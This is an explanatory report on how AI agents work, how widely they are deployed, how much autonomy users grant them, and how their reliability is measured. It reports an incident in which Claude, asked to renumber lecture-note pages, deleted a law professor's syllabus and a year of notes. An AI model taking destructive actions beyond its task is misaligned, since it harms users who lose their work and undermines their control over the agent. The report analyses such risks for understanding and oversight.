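# AI agents in use: how reliable they are and whether people know their limits

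## What an AI agent is and what the question asks

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal someone has set by planning a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. A language model on its own produces only text. Tools are functions, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending an email, that other software can run when the model writes a request for them, so some of its text has effects outside the conversation. Companies began to market agents heavily at the end of 2024. People now use them to write software, fill in forms, book travel and handle customers' requests.

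The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s, and the leading companies still emphasize different things. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, emphasizes the result, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emphasizes control, describing agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Sellers use the word even more loosely. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) list four properties that earlier research associates with agents: a division of decisions between person and machine, action in an environment, work over several steps, and some means for the user to supervise and correct the agent. They warn that some products sold as agents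 may not fully have any of these properties.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, gives a practical test for what counts as an agent. To be included, a product had to work from a general request without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

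### One request, step by step

In the invented example below, a professor asks an agent to renumber the pages in a folder of lecture notes. The steps follow the cycle in Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a technical guide to the software behind the company's agent Claude Code.

1. The software around the model sends it the professor's request, together with some standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
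2. The model outputs a request for a tool call: list the files in the folder. The model itself never touches the disk. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result, twelve file names, to the text that the model receives next.
3. The model outputs calls to read several of the files. The results show that the numbering starts again at 1 in each.
4. The model's next output contains a plan, to number all twelve files in one sequence, and the first of the edits. The software carries out the edits one after another and feeds back the result of each.
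5. A further call reopens the files to check the new numbers.
6. The model outputs a sentence for the professor, saying that the job is finished, and no tool call. The software treats the missing tool call as the end of the task.

Each pass through this cycle is a turn. Anthropic's example of fixing faulty code takes four turns, and a complicated task can take dozens of tool calls.

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so a misreading at step 3, such as taking a stray draft for a chapter, affects every later edit. The loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool, which can happen whether or not the pages are right. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the stopping rule for ordinary use as "Claude judges it has completed the task", after which the user gets back "something it believes works". A developer can also cap the number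 of turns or the money spent, but these caps only limit the length of a run and don't check whether the work is correct.

Everything in a session accumulates in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once. As the window fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic's guide says that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file that goes to the model with every request. A professor who typed "leave this year's syllabus alone" at the start of a long session might reasonably assume the instruction still applied at the end, though the summary may have left it out.

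Something similar to this example happened in November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages and lost his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the request concerned an older set of notes and that Baude found the damage when he came back from lunch. It is not known which step went wrong, because neither the exact model nor the interface is public.

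### Model and scaffold

The software that ran the commands in that example is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. When the model generates a request to delete a file, the scaffold determines whether the file is deleted.

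In Claude Code, for instance, the person setting up the agent can let some tools run without asking, block others, and make the rest wait for approval. When the scaffold refuses a call, it sends the model a rejection message instead of a result, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. The scaffold also determines what the user can undo. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the software copies a file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but this does not cover changes to databases and other remote systems.

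Two products can therefore share a model and behave quite differently. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents used models from just three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together. It notes that the same agent reaches different data, with different stakes, on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. A test of the model alone leaves out most of these factors. If Baude's notes had existed only on his own disk, the same deletion by the same model would have been permanent.

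### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot given the professor's request would explain how to renumber the pages and might supply a short program to do it. If that program contained a mistaken delete command, nothing would happen until the professor ran it. An agent that made the same mistake might delete the files before the professor saw the mistake. Staufer and colleagues make this distinction, saying that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

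The word "often" is a fair qualification, because a chatbot's words can hurt somebody without any further action, and an agent that only prepares drafts for a person to send is not much more dangerous than a chatbot. A person, even if a careless one, normally stands between a chatbot's error and its consequence. When an agent acts for the user, someone has to put that check back, for example through a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. Otherwise the check comes afterwards, when the user looks at the result. Agents are attractive partly because they make this attention unnecessary. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes an agent handling a complex project "while you focus on other priorities".

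A single product can be both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and operates websites from the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues suggest that its users may not foresee which requests will trigger real actions.

### Five levels of autonomy

"With little supervision" is vague, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a way to make it precise. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and divides it into five levels according to the user's role. The levels apply to the lecture notes as follows.

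| Level | The user's role | The renumbering request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The professor works through the files and decides how to number them. The agent numbers a file when asked. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Professor and agent settle a plan and share out the files. The professor can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks whether the appendix should continue the sequence. The professor answers and can request changes. |
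| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck or needs a yes or no, for instance before deleting a file. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The professor can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues use a different running example, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, the tools and the computer the same throughout. Their example helps show the boundary between L3 and L4, which is the hardest to see. Before writing the report, the L3 agent may ask what the user wants from it. The L4 agent has already picked a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks only for confirmation. The user has a say in both cases, but at L4 can only accept or refuse a choice the agent has already made.

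Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. In Claude Code, for example, a keyboard shortcut changes the permission mode, which changes the user's role but not the model or the tools. In one mode, the software asks the user before editing files or running commands. In another, an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking.

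*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model selects the tools, then determines whether the program continues, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. The same agent can rank very differently on the two scales. An agent that writes its own renumbering script but waits for the professor to approve each command is near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and near the bottom of Feng and colleagues'. Mitchell and colleagues have a good reason for measuring the model's control. They argue that risk to people grows as users give up control, and new code can do things that nobody anticipated. But the user's role is a better guide to what a person needs to know,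 because it determines which mistakes that person can stop.

Engineers have long used scales of this kind, from a ten-level scheme for remotely operating undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation for cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. A single product can have more than one level. Staufer and colleagues place HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, at L1 to L3 while a company is designing them and at L5 once a change in the company's data can trigger them.

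### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties share responsibility for what an agent does. The developer builds it. The deployer puts it to work in a business or service. The user gives it tasks or is served by it, often without having chosen it. (Feng and colleagues define the user more narrowly, as whoever issues the initial request, and allow that this may be another AI agent.)

In Baude's case the chain was short, with Anthropic as the developer and Baude both putting the agent to work and giving it the task. The chain is longer with Breeze. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot builds the platform, a business configures the agent, and that business's customers may deal with the result. Staufer and colleagues note that no one in such a chain sees all of it, because the platform company cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. So the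 party that knows most about how an agent tends to fail may have no contact with the people its failures hurt. Any warning has to pass from one party to the next, and each can assume that another has passed it on.

### Four claims

The worry that people trust agents too far, and that nobody has told them better, contains four separate claims.

1. People and organisations use AI agents widely and give them real freedom to act.
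2. Agents are less reliable than they appear.
3. Users and organisations do not know this well enough.
4. Developers and deployers have not adequately warned them.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The claim about use concerns both the number of users and the autonomy levels of their agents, since a million people with L1 assistants run a different risk from a thousand with L5 agents. The claim about reliability concerns the gap between how consistently an agent performs and how consistent it seems, so it would be false of an agent that failed constantly and looked as if it would. Reliability also differs from capability, which is what an agent can do at least some of the time. In the claim about understanding, what counts as "well enough" depends on the stakes, so a professor who gives the agent a spare copy of the notes needs to know very little about it.

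Understanding an agent's limits and being warned about them are independent, so people who misjudge an agent may still have been warned. Anthropic, for example, warns in its documentation that early instructions can get lost. A professor could read that sentence, think it applies only to long programming sessions, and miss the danger in sending the agent into a folder of lecture notes with a single caution at the start. A programmer who once wiped a disk with a badly written script may understand the danger without having read anything from the agent's developer, and keep backups out of any agent's reach.

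Evidence that users misjudge agents therefore cannot settle whether companies warned them, and evidence of warnings cannot settle whether users understand the limits. A survey showing that users overrate agents leaves open whether companies failed to state the limits or stated them without effect. A clear statement in a manual doesn't prove that anyone at risk has seen it, and a warning is adequate only if it reaches that person in time to avoid a specific harm. The distinction also affects what would help. Companies can write missing warnings, but if people have read the warnings and still misjudge the agent, more text may achieve little, and a scaffold that cannot delete the only copy of a file would protect them better.

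## Where agents are used and how much they do unsupervised

An agent's freedom depends heavily on the kind of product it is. Staufer and colleagues sort 30 agents by how people operate them into 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 company workflow agents. They used public documents and demonstrations up to the end of 2025 and ran no tests, so their autonomy levels describe the most a product allows, and users may permit less.

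### Three kinds of product

| Kind of product | Examples | What it can touch | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with tools | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | A computer that the developer hosts, or the user's own files and programs | L1 to L3, higher for some functions |
| Browser agent | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | Web pages, by clicking, typing and moving between them | L4 to L5 |
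| Company workflow agent | Microsoft Copilot Studio, HubSpot Breeze | Customer records, internal databases and other business software | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 in operation |

A chat assistant usually carries out a batch of actions, replies, and waits for the next message, so the user can regularly check what it has done. Products differ a good deal in what they can damage. ChatGPT Agent works on an OpenAI-hosted computer and asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying. Claude Code works in folders on the user's own machine, and by default it asks first. Within a single chat product, Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research", a function that gathers material for a long report, at L3 to L5.

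A browser agent operates websites much as a person would, so it can reach accounts that its user is signed in to. Staufer and colleagues rate these agents highest for autonomy because users have little chance to step in once a task has begun. Users of Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent can't easily steer the agent between sending a request and getting the result. Some browser agents stop for approval at logins and payments, but Comet goes ahead without asking.

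Company workflow agents connect to business software, mostly to look up and update records. They have access to less than browser agents do. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, work mainly on the company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company. But company agents can be hard to stop. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products, three of them company platforms, even though all four can run on their own. On some platforms the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from service.

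### Why company agents gain autonomy when they go live

A hypothetical retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. An employee sets out the steps on a screen: when an email mentions a refund, the agent should look up the order, check it against the returns policy, issue the money and write a reply. During setup, the employee makes all the important decisions, and the platform's own AI at most suggests a step. Once the employee switches the agent on, an incoming email starts it, even at night, without anyone typing a request or waiting for an answer. The agent's model and permissions have not changed, but it has more autonomy because the employee is no longer there to make the decisions.

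Staufer and colleagues found this pattern in six products, including Google's Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but whoever sets up the agent can change that, and an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without any approval. The employee designing the agent therefore has to foresee every case that should go to a person, or the agent will handle an unusual refund request, for example, like an ordinary one.

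Most companies seem to give agents less freedom than the platforms allow. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems that were in live use or on trial between April and November 2025, and interviewed 20 development teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams had often accepted a less capable agent so that they could control it. Many started with their own employees as users, because mistakes inside the company do less harm and someone is usually at hand to notice them.

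An agent limited to ten steps can still do damage, since deleting a folder takes only one. Agents may also run unwatched until a human checks the result. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as estimates for agents in general. Their study is better evidence of why careful teams restrict their agents than of how many teams do so.

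### How many businesses use agents

The most familiar adoption figure comes from a McKinsey (2025) survey from June and July of that year, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. The survey had 1,993 participants, each answering for their employer, though Staufer and colleagues, who cite the result, describe the sample as 1,993 companies. The 62% consists of 39% whose organisations were only experimenting and 23% whose organisations were "scaling" agents, meaning that they were extending deployment and adoption within at least one business function. No more than 10% reported scaling agents in any single function, such as marketing or IT.

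McKinsey repeated the survey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40% at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but had stayed at about 22% at smaller ones. The share reporting no use of agents fell only from 30% to 27% at the large organisations and from 42% to 41% at the smaller ones. Few organisations therefore seem to have started using agents that year, and the growth came mainly from large organisations that had already been trying them. Even in IT, the function where agents were most common, only 12% of all respondents reported scaling them.

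Other surveys give very different results. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports one by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) covers another by the investment firm Georgian and the research firm NewtonX. *AI Adoption Research*, from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on a telephone survey the department commissioned and is a rare official source with a separate figure for agents.

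| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,993 individuals, June to July 2025 | At least experimenting with agents | 62% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 individuals, May to June 2026 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones |
| CrewAI, in Digital Commerce 360 | 500 senior executives at large companies, published February 2026 | Already using agents | 65% |
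| Georgian and NewtonX, in Hemmadi | Executives at large and growing business-software companies, published May 2026 | Having adopted agentic AI | 44% in Canada; 67% across the US, UK and Israel |
| DSIT | 3,500 UK businesses with at least five employees, February to May 2025 | Using agentic AI, trials included | 7% of the 16% that used any AI, or about 1% of all businesses |

Much of the gap between 1% and 67% comes from differences in who was surveyed. DSIT weighted its results to match the size and sector of British businesses, most of which are small. More than a third of McKinsey's 2026 respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Georgian's respondents all worked in software. The mix of firms also affects estimates of AI use in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues,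 2026) used about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. A comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026) includes estimates for American firms from 18% to 78%, depending on the survey and the weighting.

A company may count as using AI even if only a few of its employees do. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms in the bank's region used AI. At the typical firm that used it, 17% of workers did.

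Respondents can also disagree about what an agent is. McKinsey told its respondents that agents are systems built on large AI models that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. DSIT's researchers found in follow-up interviews that few business people knew the term "agentic AI" and very few could explain it. Some may have counted a simple website chatbot as an agent, and others may not have recognised an agent inside their office software.

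A survey's sponsor can also affect its results. CrewAI has an obvious interest in showing that agents are already normal, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. That doesn't make their numbers false, but an interested sponsor can choose to interview senior executives, who may know more about their company's plans than about its daily work. DSIT doesn't sell agents, but its survey dates from early 2025, so its 1% figure is probably too low for today.

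Newer official surveys don't show how many businesses use agents, because they either count agents together with other tools or leave them out. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has a single category for "virtual agents or chat bots". ONS, the British statistics office, lists large language models, image tools and robotics but gives no figure for agents. The surveys do provide a rough upper limit. In spring 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses used AI of any kind, and in June, 35% of British firms with ten or more employees did. The share that knowingly run agents must be smaller. But employees may use agents without their company's knowledge. ONS found that 55% of workers reported using AI for work or education, well above the rate for businesses.

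### What users let a coding agent do

Developers' logs are better evidence of how much freedom people give their agents than surveys are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on logs of Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from beginning to end. It also draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers have built on Claude, but Anthropic can examine these only one call at a time.

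The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled, possibly because the new users gave Claude different work.

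People also gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without permission prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people who had completed around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers supervise by approving each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

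That is plausible, and it fits users' most common reason for interrupting, which was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But an interruption shows only that somebody was watching that run, not whether anyone was watching the other 91%. Some interruptions also had little to do with supervision, such as when Claude was slow or had stopped responding. The comparison covers only people who joined after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was an exceptionally heavy user and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Part of the rise may therefore reflect differences between users rather than changes in individual users.

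Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made by the customers' agents. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls exaggerates the share of programming, because a single coding job can involve hundreds of small edits. Even so, most experience with agents so far probably comes from a field where people can test the result and restore an earlier version.

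About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications from limited information, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the riskier actions were simulations. Human involvement was lower on harder work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

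### Could agents handle more freedom than they get?

Anthropic argues that agents could work unsupervised for longer than people let them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". The longest runs lengthened steadily and didn't jump when a new model came out, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest runs in ordinary use lasted about 42 minutes.

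The METR comparison is the weakest of these, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's five-hour figure is the time a person would need, and a model may do the same work much faster. The tests also took place in an idealised setting where mistakes had no consequences. Finally, the estimate is for a 50% success rate, and few people would let an agent use their accounts unsupervised for a job it fails half the time.

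Anthropic's evidence supports the narrower claim that models can sometimes complete longer unattended jobs than most users give them. Whether users should grant more autonomy depends on how often the jobs fail and how bad the failures are, which run times don't measure. More capable models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so the gap between what models can do and what users give them to do may well have grown, but a wider gap would not by itself justify more autonomy.

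### Directing an agent without knowing how to code

People who cannot read or write code will have to direct agents if agents are to spread beyond software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines how this works in practice, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per user message on average, and occasionally more than a hundred.

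Anthropic used Claude to infer each person's occupation from the content of the session and to judge whether the session had succeeded. The strictest measure, "verified success", required firm evidence, such as passing software tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met this standard 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%.

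Knowledge of the task itself made a bigger difference. Anthropic's study would count an accountant who has never used the programming language Python as an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and notice when it mishandles an unusual case. Sessions by people the study rated as novices at their task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the rest.

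People without a programming background can direct a coding agent, provided they know what a correct result looks like. This finding is less certain because Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a person whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than one whose agent keeps making mistakes. Anthropic also counted the user's confirmation as firm evidence of success, although someone who can't read code may confirm a program with a hidden fault. It did not follow the work after the session ended, so it doesn't know how much of it later proved faulty.

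The study also leaves out sessions in which no person takes part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure for human planning therefore describes only the more closely supervised part of Claude Code's use. Both studies cover only Anthropic's models, and people may use other companies' agents differently.

### Personal agents for everyone

Until recently, people who wanted an agent to run errands usually had to seek out a fairly technical product. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched a personal agent called Muse for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that people can give it tasks through a separate app or in a WhatsApp chat. Muse can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and it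 can work for months towards a goal such as setting up a business.

Muse combines features of the older kinds of product. It looks like a chat assistant and operates websites like a browser agent. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it also acts "proactively" by making unrequested suggestions. Meta says that once a person has shared a goal, Muse "advances the work on its own". That would place it at L4 or L5, depending on which actions it stops to ask about.

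The agent needs correspondingly broad access. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) describes an agent that can enter a person's other apps, make payments and even sell a car. It also reports that Meta released the agent despite concerns inside the company about how it handled its access. Meta has responded to such concerns mostly with privacy measures. Each user's agent and data sit on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from other people's, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) notes a promise to keep conversations away from advertising. These measures may well protect the user's data from outsiders, but they do little to stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has, for example by emailing the wrong person.

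Competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI introduced Dots, an "always-on" agent that runs on its GPT-6 Astra model, according to *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (International Business Times, 2026). Meta released a version of Muse for small companies on 30 September (Hale, *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*, 2026). *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) also names Gemini Spark, OpenClaw and Hermes as agents that read people's email and shop for them.

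It is not clear how many people use any of these. Ortutay's launch-day report ended with the question of whether people would use Muse at all. In October, The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) still treated such agents' safety for users and value to businesses as things their makers had yet to prove. The consumer launches are therefore good evidence of how much access companies now ask for, but they show very little about how many people have granted it.

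## Capability and reliability

While capability only requires that an agent succeed some of the time, reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Seeing an agent finish a difficult job once shows something about its capability but little about whether it would succeed again. The procedure for auditing agent test results in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore repeats every task five times. It treats a pass that holds only one time in five as "luck recorded as competence", and it excludes runs that failed for outside reasons, such as exhausted credit.

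### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). A programmer who can test five suggested repairs will almost always find one that works, but if a customer service department needs the same request handled correctly five times in a row, the agent will fail at least once in about two out of five such runs.

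Agents with the same average can also differ from each other, depending on how their failures fall across tasks.

| How the agent reaches an average of 90% | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 99.999% | 59% |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks, and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half | 99.98% | 66% |
| It always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

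All three agents would score about 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once. The last agent is the best for unattended work, provided someone can identify the tasks it always fails and not assign them to it. It also has the lowest pass@5, so a company that ranked agents by whether any of five attempts succeeded would put it last.

The formulas assume that runs are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under stress, warns that repeated runs often are not. For instance, five runs on the same overloaded server may fail together.

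Testers also have to estimate these chances from a small number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in three runs out of five. Those runs form ten pairs, of which nine contain at least one success and three contain two, so the estimates are 90% for pass@2 and 30% for pass^2. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula for pass@k, given c successes in N runs, as 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from N. When pass@k is much higher than the single-run rate, the agent can find solutions, but not consistently. Developers may try to close that gap with more training, but pass@k does not predict how much the gap will shrink.

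*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Capability and reliability come apart on the tasks it solves only sometimes. (The paper uses the average success rate as its measure of capability, which is stricter than asking whether an agent can ever do the task.)

Recent models still solve many tasks on some attempts but not others. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis published in October, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of the 48 tasks in one group at least once in three attempts, but only 15 of them all three times. Results varied widely by model and kind of task. GPT-6 Astra solved the same tasks on every attempt in the group that the benchmark labels "stop". In another group, 11 of the 13 agents had no task that they solved all three times.

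### How errors add up over many steps

A job such as renumbering a folder of notes takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. People would be unlikely to notice the difference between these two agents in a short demonstration.

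Agents do better than this when they notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent still makes a mistake at one step in a hundred but fixes nine out of ten of them, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success returns to about 90%. Repair makes up much of the work in long programming jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

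But an agent can only repair a mistake if something shows that it has made one. A crashing program produces an error message, but an agent that takes a stray draft for a chapter gets no such signal, and it may well misread the draft again when it rereads its work. Agents also cannot undo some of the mistakes they notice, such as sending an email or deleting a folder that has no copy. The 37% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small error rates compound, but only tests on whole tasks can show how often agents really fail at long jobs.

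### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Testers also cannot list the conditions in advance, because an agent may come across any web page, tool or instruction. The Princeton researchers instead looked at what safety-critical industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, require of their systems. They found four recurring concerns and devised measures for each, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

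| Dimension | What it concerns | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing when it runs again under the same conditions | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | Whether it keeps working when wording, data formats or tools change | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1 |
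| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm results | 1 − (share of tasks with violations × their average severity) |

The consistency formula gives 1 for a task that an agent gets right in all five runs, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. It gives 1 again for no successes, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from capability, and an agent that always fails is consistent. The full consistency score also includes how much the agent's sequence of actions and its costs vary between runs.

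Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers measure it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating how often the success has the higher confidence. An agent that assigned confidence at random would score about 0.5.

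An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence separating successes from failures, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and gives its confidence as 70% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% that went wrong. A second agent might claim 95% confidence in all its successes and 90% in all its failures. It is grossly overconfident about the failures, but a company that sent every task below 93% to an employee would catch them all. The Brier score, the predictability measure in the table, penalises both faults.

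The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its average and hide the problem. They treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet, as does Princeton's *Methodology*, a guide to the study's online dashboard.

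Even on its own, the safety score can hide rare but severe violations. The study assigns violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), and so does one that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks, though few businesses would consider the two equally safe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which adopts many of the Princeton measures, avoids a combined score and recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing.

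### What the Princeton study found

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 tasks for a general assistant, from simple look-ups to jobs that combine web browsing, files and code. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that earlier work had verified as error-free.

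Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of the data it received. When it finished, they asked how confident it was and used a language model to judge whether it had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. *New Paper* summarised an earlier draft, which covered 14 models and reached much the same conclusion. Readers then found a mistake in how the draft calculated consistency, so the published version is the better source.

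Consistency was low for every model. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved before, and they took similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

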